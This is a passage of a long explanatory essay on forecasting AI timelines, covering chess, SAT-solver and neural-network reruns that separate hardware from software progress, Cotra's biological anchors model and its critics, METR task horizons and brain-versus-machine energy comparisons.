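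Grace's chess data show why the contribution of hardware is hard to isolate. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Elo is a rating of playing strength, and a lead of 100 points means winning roughly 65% of the time. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted estimates for the cores and the operating system, which left 0 to 30 points for the faster processor. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling processor speed adds 60 points.

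The choice of fields also affects the result. Algorithms for mixed integer programming, a method of planning and scheduling, roughly doubled in speed every year, but people had singled them out because they had improved so much. In competitions for logic solvers, where the organisers planned the measurements in advance, performance improved by only 5% to 15% a year. Grace called her study a collection of "first glances", and AI Impacts warns that nobody has updated the study's findings since 2013, although machine learning has sped up.

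### Old solvers on a new computer

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared hardware and software progress directly by running old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. SAT, the Boolean satisfiability problem, is the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 each ran on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

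| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer beat old software on the new one, 94 to 80. If each team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers finished, they tie at 124.

Starting from the old solvers on the old computer, new software alone adds 41 solved problems and new hardware alone adds 27, but together they add 138. Software therefore gets credit for 41 of the 138 if it is upgraded first and 111 if hardware is upgraded first, so no single percentage describes its share. The gap between these figures depends on the test problems, which Fichte and colleagues chose to be hard for old machines but not hopeless.

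The results for individual solvers are another reason to doubt that software has a "level". MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because it was tuned for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress, going from 73 problems to 76, while siege went from 37 to 93.

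Much of the work went into finding software and machines that still worked. Fichte et al. collected about a dozen old computers from friends and colleagues, and compared the search for old source code to "digging through a burnt library". One well-known solver was available only as a compiled program that would not run on modern Linux. Benchmarking more than ten solvers takes months of computer time but little human attention.

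### Modern chess on a 1994 processor

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes running about 10,000 matches between the chess program Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older programs. He simulated slower computers rather than using old machines. To do this, he limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmark results to work out which real processor each limit represented.

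The chess program Stockfish played at about 3,400 Elo at 2019 speeds. Slowing it to 68 million instructions per second lowered its rating to 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run it at that speed, since it manages 70 million. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, so better software could have beaten him three years earlier on an ordinary computer. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), reports that Stockfish still played at about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop.

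The simulation limited Stockfish's speed but not its memory. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke says Stockfish had 1 GB, which was almost unheard of on a 486. A participant in a computer-chess forum thread, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, recalls that such machines typically had 4 to 8 MB. Hippke found elsewhere that the memory Stockfish uses to store positions has little effect on its rating, so the bigger doubt is whether the program would fit in a typical machine's memory at all.

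Paul Christiano wanted to know how much of this progress came from fitting programs to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for two measurements:

- how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old one that has its original hardware
- how much computing power an old program needs to beat a new one that has modern hardware

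The first measures improvement at the task the old program was built for. The second also includes gains that appear only on bigger computers. Christiano asked for results without endgame tables or learned rules of thumb that took more computation to produce than was available in the old period, since those are partly a product of hardware.

The two measurements can give very different answers. According to graphs Hippke made later, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware looks more important for that target. If the target is instead the playing strength of 2015, software looks far more important, because no practical amount of hardware brings the old program up to that level.

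Hippke also tried the second measurement, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The leading program of 1997 had no interface that modern testing tools could use, so he chose a rival, Rebel 6. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games he ran overnight. Based on the ratings, he expected one draw in about 2,200 games, so ten draws would have taken 15 days of computing, or about a day on a 16-core machine.

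Hippke settled for comparing versions of the chess engine Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, while good desktop processors became eight times as fast over the same period. Thirty-two is five doublings and eight is three, so software contributed about five-eighths of the progress. The software gain works out to a factor of 1.54 a year, although Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

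Hippke's estimate that hardware accounts for 30% to 50% of the progress is probably too high. He divided the 189 points that the faster processor adds by the rating gap between the versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on who measures it. Both gaps seem to compare the versions on equal hardware, so they exclude the processor's contribution. Adding the 189 points to each gap lowers the hardware share to between 23% and 33%.

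Neural networks complicate the comparison further. Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, can outperform conventional programs on modern machines, but on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium it needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo. Which program is better therefore depends on the computer. A reader of Christiano's post gave a more extreme example from Go. The neural network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level with one simulated game per move, and older programs cannot match it even on large clusters. But training its network required hardware that did not exist in the 1990s. The reader concluded that the experiment would reveal little about the future of AI unless it dealt with neural networks. Christiano was less sure, because he thought results from several other fields would still be some evidence about neural networks.

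Another reader objected that chess has an unusually long record because its progress was unusually steady. Software for some problems didn't improve for decades, while other problems became far easier after a single paper, so chess may not be typical of AI.

### A 1989 network with 2022 methods

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5% of the test images. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and applied modern methods to it. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast. The original images were lost, so he made similar ones by shrinking digits from a later collection.

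He then changed the training method but kept the network's size fixed, so a 1989 machine could have run the result just as quickly:

| Version, with each change added to the last | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern measure of error during training | 87 |
| Modern optimiser, which decides how to adjust the parameters | 72 |
| Training images also shifted by a pixel | 43 |
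| Some units switched off at random during training, and a simpler activation function | 32 |

Thirty-three years of research cut the errors by about 60%. The improved version needed 80 passes through the training images instead of 23, and training it would have taken almost 12 days in 1989.

More data also reduced the errors. With about seven times as many training images, they fell from 82 to 54 using the old methods, and to 24 using the modern methods as well. Neither axis of AI Impacts' model covers the gain from data. Karpathy also ran out of improvements that worked on a network this small. Several important later inventions help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that further large gains would have required a bigger computer.

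This experiment needed by far the least computation. At the laptop's speed, 80 passes take only about five minutes. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned the work into teaching notebooks in which students reproduce the 1989 result and then improve it with modern techniques.

### Three times a year or sixty

Researchers usually measure software progress in language models by how quickly the training compute needed for a given performance falls. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate this rate. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), nearly a threefold fall each year.

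*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability might be falling by a factor of 60 each year, about twenty times the threefold estimate. Over two years, a threefold annual fall would cut the compute needed by a factor of 9, and a sixtyfold annual fall would cut it by a factor of 3,600.

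Ho and colleagues' figure measures progress in text prediction, while the higher figure is for reaching a general level of capability that another developer has already reached. A short period of extra training can greatly improve a model's results on reasoning or programming tests but barely change how well it predicts ordinary text. A developer who is catching up can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, without counting the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes general capability easier to measure by putting many tests on one scale, but it does not separate better algorithms from better data.

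Scale is another reason a single annual rate can mislead. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature for less than another tenfold, making the total less than 100-fold.

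Larger gains appeared when they compared how designs improve with size. Most came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network with memory, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of compute. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the old design and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where C is training compute in units that make the two designs equal at C = 1. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs:

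- compute for the old design = C^(b/a)
- advantage of the new design = C^(b/a) ÷ C = C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 1.5 times a, the new design is 10 times as efficient at C = 100 and 1,000 times as efficient at C = 1,000,000. The design is the same at both points, so a developer who only bought more hardware would appear to be making rapid progress in software.

With these effects included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain. Their results suggest that software for small models has improved much more slowly than the usual figures imply, and that the gains at large scale depend on having the hardware, a dependence that AI Impacts' rectangle leaves out.

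These rates also cannot be used directly in the baseline calculation, which is about the computing speed needed to run a system. A better training method may leave that speed unchanged, as it did for Karpathy's digit reader.

### What a small rerun can measure

A few weeks of work can refute the claim that progress on a particular task comes almost entirely from hardware, as the SAT and chess experiments both did. A researcher who reruns such an experiment at several levels of performance and publishes the whole curve can also show how much the answer depends on the level chosen. Hippke's comparison of old and new versions of Stockfish still needs longer games, which would take mostly computer time.

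Reruns of this kind provide much less evidence about the largest AI systems. A digit reader with 9,760 parameters cannot benefit from methods that help only large networks, and chess has a fixed goal that programmers worked towards for decades. Testing a large system directly usually costs too much. If a modern model costs $10 million to train and an older design needs 1,000 times as much compute to match it, training the older design costs $10 billion.

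Researchers can instead train both designs at several small sizes and extrapolate the trends. This is much more informative than a test at one size, but the result depends on the trends continuing over many orders of magnitude, and nobody can afford to check them at the largest sizes.

Reruns also start with methods that someone has already discovered. Karpathy knew which changes to try because other researchers had spent decades experimenting on faster computers, so some of the 60% reduction in errors may be due to hardware. AI Impacts suggested interviewing AI researchers, since they probably notice when a faster machine makes a new method possible. A few dozen interviews would cost less than recovering one lost chess program, though the answers would be imprecise.

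## How many years each uncertainty is worth in timeline models

A tenfold error in the number of synapses moves a hardware date exactly as far as a tenfold error in the price of chips. Both multiply the cost, so all that matters is how many orders of magnitude are in doubt and how quickly progress covers them. The conversion is the same for every input:

- years at stake = orders of magnitude of uncertainty × years per tenfold gain
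- years per tenfold gain = 1 ÷ log₁₀(growth factor per year)

The growth rate depends on what a forecaster tracks. The price of computing falls slowly, but the compute used to train the largest AI models also grows because companies spend more each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's model, uses Epoch AI's estimates that the compute available for a leading training run grows 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make each FLOP three times as useful each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that "effective compute" grows about 10.7-fold a year. The table adds a fivefold rate to show the effect of faster growth in training compute.

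| What grows | Growth per year | Years per tenfold gain | Worth of the baseline's four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, AI Impacts' 2015 trend | 1.8-fold | 4 | 16 years |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips bought 2023 to 2025 | 1.5-fold | 5.8 | 23 years |
| Training compute | 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 7.2 years |
| Training compute, faster boom | 5-fold | 1.4 | 5.7 years |
| Effective compute | 10.7-fold | 1.0 | 3.9 years |

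The same uncertainty about brain computation therefore adds 23 years of uncertainty to a forecast that relies only on falling chip prices, but about four years to one that assumes the current boom will continue. The lower figures apply only while the boom lasts. If spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, only falling computing prices would still help, and each order of magnitude of computation would again take nearly six years.

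### Biological anchors, step by step

The baseline's four orders of magnitude describe the computing speed needed to run a system. Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train one, and when a developer could afford that. Her target is a "transformative model", whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI lays out the steps.

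1. Start with an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, and adjust it for how efficient today's neural networks seem to be. The result is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.
2. Work out the model's number of parameters, assuming the same ratio of parameters to FLOP per subjective second as in existing networks.
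3. Estimate how many data points it takes to train that many parameters. Cotra used a scaling law in which the data grow with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.
4. Choose an "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. If the model answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, one sentence may be enough. If it plans projects, it may have to work for weeks before anyone can judge the result.
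5. Multiply: training compute = FLOP per subjective second × data points × subjective seconds per data point.

Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she made three versions of this calculation, called the neural network anchors. She added three other anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The genome anchor assumes that the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

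The last step is to estimate when the training run becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The first of the two right-hand columns uses that rate and the second uses the 10.7-fold rate. Both start from 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

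| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Reached at 2.5-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2032 | 2024 |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 15% | 10³² | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2044 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2055 | 2033 |
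| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2037 |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The table's dates come from a simpler calculation than Cotra's. It leaves out her 1% cap on spending as a share of the largest economy's GDP and her assumption that price improvements level off after six orders of magnitude. Including these limits would make the dates for the expensive anchors later. The simpler calculation still comes close to her result. The middle of her distribution falls in the medium-horizon anchor, which the table dates to 2048, and her full model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2050.

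### What moves the median

The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s affects training compute in the neural network anchors in two ways. If the estimate is ten times as high, the model uses ten times as much compute on each data point. It also has ten times as many parameters, so training it takes 10⁰·⁸, or about six, times as much data. Training compute therefore rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

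| Change | Orders of magnitude of training compute | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s ten times as high | 1.8 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Brain FLOP/s from the bottom to the top of the baseline | 7.2 | 18 | 7.0 |
| Medium horizon replaced by long horizon | 2.5 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Horizon of 1 second replaced by 10⁹ seconds | 9 | 23 | 8.7 |
| Medium horizon replaced by evolution anchor | 6.5 | 17 | 6.3 |

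For the full mixture of anchors, a tenfold change in the brain estimate moves the median slightly less than the table shows, because the lifetime and genome anchors rise only tenfold and the evolution anchor does not depend on the human brain. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, and the table supports this. The brain estimate is nearly as large a source, and it matters more here than in the simple hardware calculation because errors in it count almost twice.

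Astral Codex Ten reports that the result of Cotra's model hardly changes if a forecaster drops every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. The low-compute and high-compute anchors roughly cancel. This is a little uncomfortable, since nobody designed them to, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* says that the economist David Roodman's main criticism when he reviewed the draft was the mixing of anchors. Changing several assumptions together has a larger effect. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's median as 2040 under her aggressive settings and 2090 under her conservative ones, with 2050 in between.

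Her largest known error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%. Correcting this number in the simplified model moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2035. A forecaster would have to cut the brain estimate about 800-fold to move the date by the same 13 years. In 2025, John Crox recalculated a later version of the model with all of Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030.

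Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on, and she based her estimate of it mainly on one study of image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model treated the rate of progress as a fixed number instead of a range, so her uncertainty about it did not widen her forecast much. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Hobbhahn changed the parameters he disagreed with and ran the model again. In a note added in December 2023 to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he put his own median at 2030 or earlier.

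The model also left out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and this omission mattered about as much. When Tom Davidson added that possibility in 2023, the model's median moved from 2053 to 2043. At Cotra's growth rates, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s at each end would shift the forecast by less than ten years.

### A human lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest of the six to check, because developers have already passed it. A person who is 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds:

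- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-3's training compute fell just short of one lifetime of brain computation in 2020. Google's PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had passed it by 2022. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty lifetimes. If training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 6 × 10²⁶, or more than 600 lifetimes.

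Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's guide, she started from a figure of about 10²⁷, already a thousand times the product above. The difference probably reflects her view that engineers' first attempts are usually much less efficient than nature. She also gave the anchor little weight because the unadjusted version implied a good chance that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used enough computation to be transformative.

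Passing 10²⁴ FLOP refutes the simple prediction that a lifetime of brain computation would be enough with the methods of the time. Even the top of the baseline range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives only 10²⁶ FLOP, which training runs would have reached around 2025 at the same rate of growth. Cotra's 10²⁸ FLOP is measured in terms of 2020 algorithms, so later improvements in algorithms count towards it. At Epoch AI's rates, developers passed that threshold around 2024.

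None of this shows that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low for the brain. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so a lifetime may be more like the final stage of training than the whole of it. People can also choose what to study next, while a language model trains on the text it is given.

In the comments on Cotra's 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, readers argued about how much data a person learns from. One estimated that the senses deliver about 10¹⁵ bits in thirty years, of which only about 10¹⁰ are language. People learn from far less language than a language model does, but they may learn from more data in total if everything they see and hear is counted.

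Another reader argued that the brain may be larger than it needs to be. In 2022 researchers showed with the language model Chinchilla that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a smaller model trained on more data often does better than a larger one trained on less. An animal cannot easily get more data, because doubling it would mean living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Large brains might therefore have evolved to compensate for limited data. If so, a machine with plenty of data could match a person while using far fewer FLOP/s than the brain performs.

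The same result had the opposite effect on Cotra's forecast. She had based the model's size on the brain, and Chinchilla implied that the data needed to train a model grows in proportion to its number of parameters, instead of to that number raised to the power 0.8. A tenfold higher brain estimate then raises training compute 100-fold instead of 63-fold.

### A forecast of less than 1%

Brain estimates can also support very long timelines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%. Their standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding because machines must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. The steps include inventing the algorithms (60%), making cheap and capable robots (60%), producing enough chips and electricity (46%) and avoiding delays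 from wars (70%). They gave the lowest probability, 16%, to running an AI equivalent to one person for less than $25 an hour.

That 16% depends on three estimates:

- the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and AGI has an 80% chance of needing an amount within four orders of magnitude of that
- computer hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain
- hardware will improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years

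Their price forecast has held up reasonably well. Two orders of magnitude in 15 years is a tenfold gain every 7.5 years. That is at the slow end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for chip purchases, but faster than rents have fallen recently. The gap of five orders of magnitude also still roughly holds, if their brain figure is right. At the October 2026 rent and 40% utilisation, 10²⁰ FLOP/s requires 250,000 H100s and costs $685,000 an hour, about 27,000 times their $25 limit. For 10²¹ FLOP/s, the gap is ten times as large.

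The brain figure is much harder to defend. It is three to four orders of magnitude above the top of Carlsmith's baseline, and its high end matches a level he gave less than a 10% chance of being too low. One source of such high estimates, the seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell, is also much weaker evidence now that a far smaller network can imitate the cell. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hardware would already cost about $7 an hour, well under their limit.

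Even with a corrected brain figure, the forecast would stay low for anyone who accepts the other steps. If cheap enough computing were certain, the product would rise from 0.4% to only 2.5%. Most of the pessimism comes from multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that this almost guarantees a low answer, but they argue that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. A critic would do better to question whether all ten steps are necessary, and whether working AGI algorithms would make the later ones much easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose.

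### Do facts about brains constrain the date at all?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that more careful estimates of the brain's computation would not help. He says the date depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. He argues that forecasters can graph only the first, and that even a precise hardware forecast gives no date without the other two.

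In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also objects to the comparison itself. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute. He adds that as knowledge accumulates, people find ways to build a mind with less computation. An estimate that assumes today's methods is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and should not be used as a median.

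Yudkowsky's most testable argument concerns Cotra's adjustment for better algorithms. If progress simply halves the computation needed every two to three years, researchers in 2021 should have been able to match any recent system using methods from 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power. He found that absurd because the methods that made large neural networks trainable hardly existed in 2006. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support him here. They found that the advantage of transformers grows with scale, so no fixed multiplier can describe it.

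Cotra's employer already had similar doubts. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that the organisation placed very little weight on hardware extrapolations, partly because every allowance for the difficulty of software seemed to be based on someone's intuition.

Cotra had already answered this in her report. She argued that by the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. Her forecast therefore did not assume that developers would use the method she had costed. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, made this his main defence. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the model as a soft upper limit on how long AI will take.

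*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says that Moravec's forecast looks good beside the common assumption that AI was nowhere near. Being off by a few decades is a respectable result for a technology that nobody knew how to build. The reply also concedes that if a forecaster expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to the brain, the model gives no positive reason to expect it later.

An upper limit holds only if the brute-force method works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, however large it became. So far Cotra has been closer to right on this point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that her 2050 median looked too late. He thought somebody would find a faster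 route than hers, but instead her own route turned out to be faster than she had estimated.

The upper-limit defence also works better for Karnofsky's use of the model than for Cotra's. An arrival in 2030 would be consistent with an upper limit of 2050. Cotra offered her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", after balancing reasons to think them too early and too late. An estimate of that kind can be wrong by being too late, and hers probably was.

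Cotra revised her own forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that a model would not have to do nearly everything a remote worker does, because one that automated most AI research would soon lead to automation of the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, so such a model might need only short-horizon training. This change of target lowered both the model size and the horizon in her forecast, without any new evidence about the brain.

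### What forecasters use in 2026

Many forecasters now extrapolate directly from what AI systems can do. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this horizon doubles every 170 days. At that rate, models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time about four years later, when automation might start to speed up AI research noticeably. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in the required task length shifts the forecast by about a year and a half if horizons double every 170 days, or thirteen months if they double every four months.

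The disagreement about which task length matters is smaller than that. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously once it could do tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months. Going from three weeks to three months takes about two doublings, or less than a year of progress.

Astral Codex Ten also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest horizons, since models are not transformative even though they can already do tasks that take people seconds. This inference is loose because METR measures the length of task a trained model can finish, while Cotra's horizon describes how much data it takes to judge a change during training. A model might learn from short exercises and still complete long projects, as Cotra came to think possible.

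The other common milestone is automated coding, because AI that writes software can speed up the development of its successors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, AI Futures' review of its own scenario, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding as 2029 and Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster who had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 now expects it to be faster, partly because of how useful AI has become for AI research, which speeds up progress.

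Revenue affects timeline estimates less directly. It shows what customers will pay for AI's work and helps companies finance larger training runs. If revenue stopped growing, spending would eventually have to slow, and each order of magnitude of compute still needed would take longer to gain.

These methods also have weaknesses. Tasks that a program can grade are easier for AI than the same amount of ordinary work, so a long horizon on such tasks may overstate what a model can do in an office. But forecasters can check each of their inputs within months, while no expected event would confirm an estimate of the brain's compute.

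### Energy per word

One comparison between brains and machines avoids synapses altogether. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, divides the brain's power by the speed of ordinary speech:

- 20 joules per second ÷ (200 words per minute ÷ 60) = 6 joules per word

Language models process text in tokens, about two per word, so doubling a model's measured energy per token gives roughly its energy per word, which can be compared with a person's. Twelve models running on NVIDIA's data-centre chips used clearly less energy per word than people do. The human figure includes all the energy the brain uses while a person talks, even for seeing and keeping the body alive, but a person cannot switch those functions off.

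Yudkowsky used the brain's 20 watts as an example of a useless comparison, and it is useless for predicting when an unknown machine will be built. Olin-Ammentorp compares two systems that already do the same kind of work, so he doesn't need to assume that they compute in similar ways. But his result applies only to work machines can already do, so it can't show how much energy, or how many FLOP, a model would need for a task that no model has mastered.

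The machines' advantage also depends on serving many users at once. A chip uses energy to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it spreads that energy over a batch of requests. The brain handles one stream of experience efficiently and stores far more than any single chip. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses can store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of the 170 AI chips he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes.

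People still learn with far less energy than the largest AI models. The human body uses about 100 watts, which adds up to roughly 22 million watt-hours over 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a model of about ten billion parameters. Training one of the largest models takes billions of watt-hours, as much as dozens of people use in their first 25 years.

Brain-compute estimates are still useful alongside these measurements. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level system, two or three H100s could do it, and the world's existing chips could run millions of such systems soon after someone trained the first. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same chips could run a hundredth as many. The number of systems affects how fast AI would change the economy, even if the arrival date is the same. The estimates also matter more to forecasters who expect current methods to stall,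 because they can't just extend the trend in task horizons, and further progress may have to wait for cheaper hardware.

For everyone else, a better estimate of brain computation may not change timelines much. Muehlhauser noticed in 2015 that when he persuaded people to revise one part of their reasoning about AI timelines, their dates rarely moved. He suspected that those parts had never determined the dates, and that the same might be true of his own reasoning.

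## How forecasters choose which question to answer first

If a better estimate of one input rarely changes anyone's forecast date, forecasters need a way to judge beforehand which inputs are worth studying. The simplest way is to guess how much work each project would take and how valuable it would be. AI Impacts did this for nine projects on how AI progress depends on hardware and software, estimating the hours each would take and rating its value out of ten.

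| Project | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Think through how hardware progress might affect software progress | 10 | 5 |
| Interview AI researchers about what drove the progress they saw | 20 | 7 |
| Interview them about whether faster hardware changes software research | 20 | 7 |
| Compare general models of how hardware, software and AI are related | 30 | 5 |
| Find cases where hardware stayed constant and then jumped | 80 | 4 |
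| Find old projects with huge computers, or new ones with tiny computers | 80 | 7 |
| Separate the effects of hardware and software in existing records | 100 | 8 |
| Use 1970s or 1980s methods on modern hardware | 2,000 | 8 |
| Use modern methods on 1980s hardware | 2,000 | 9 |

It is tempting to divide value by hours. The interviews then score 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 points per hour and the modern methods on 1980s hardware score 9 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0045, so the interviews look 78 times as good. But AI Impacts calls its values "merely ordinal indicators of worth", which means that a 9 is better than a 7 by some unknown amount. The ratio depends entirely on that amount:

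- if each point adds the same value, an hour of interviews is worth 78 times as much
- if each point doubles the value, it is worth 25 times as much (2⁷ ÷ 20 against 2⁹ ÷ 2,000)
- if each point multiplies the value by ten, the two projects tie (10⁷ ÷ 20 = 10⁹ ÷ 2,000)

All three readings fit the published scores. With a steeper scale still, the 2,000-hour project wins.

Ordinal scores can eliminate projects that take more time and score lower than another project. For example, an 80-hour project that scores 4 can be dropped because 20 hours of interviews score 7. Applying this rule to the table removes four of the nine projects and leaves the 10-hour one, both sets of interviews, the study of existing records and the modern methods on 1980s hardware. Choosing among those five requires knowing how much more valuable one is than another. The elimination also assumes that the projects don't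 help one another, but AI Impacts thought some did. It recommended combining the 10-hour project with interviews, because researchers would know which models were plausible and a forecaster who had thought about the models would ask better questions.

AI Impacts later listed promising projects without estimates of hours or scores. It chose projects that seemed tractable and important, and marked the ones that outsiders could do alone. One of its reasons for studying how much hardware and software each contribute to progress was that the answer would help forecasters decide what to study next, a benefit that would be hard to score. If most progress comes from software, chip prices and synapse counts deserve less of their time.

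### Which input causes the spread

For the inputs to the brain calculation, forecasters can do better than intuition. The usual measure of uncertainty is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When inputs multiply and their errors are independent, their variances add, provided that everything is in orders of magnitude. If every point in a range is equally likely, the variance is the square of the range's width divided by 12. For the baseline:

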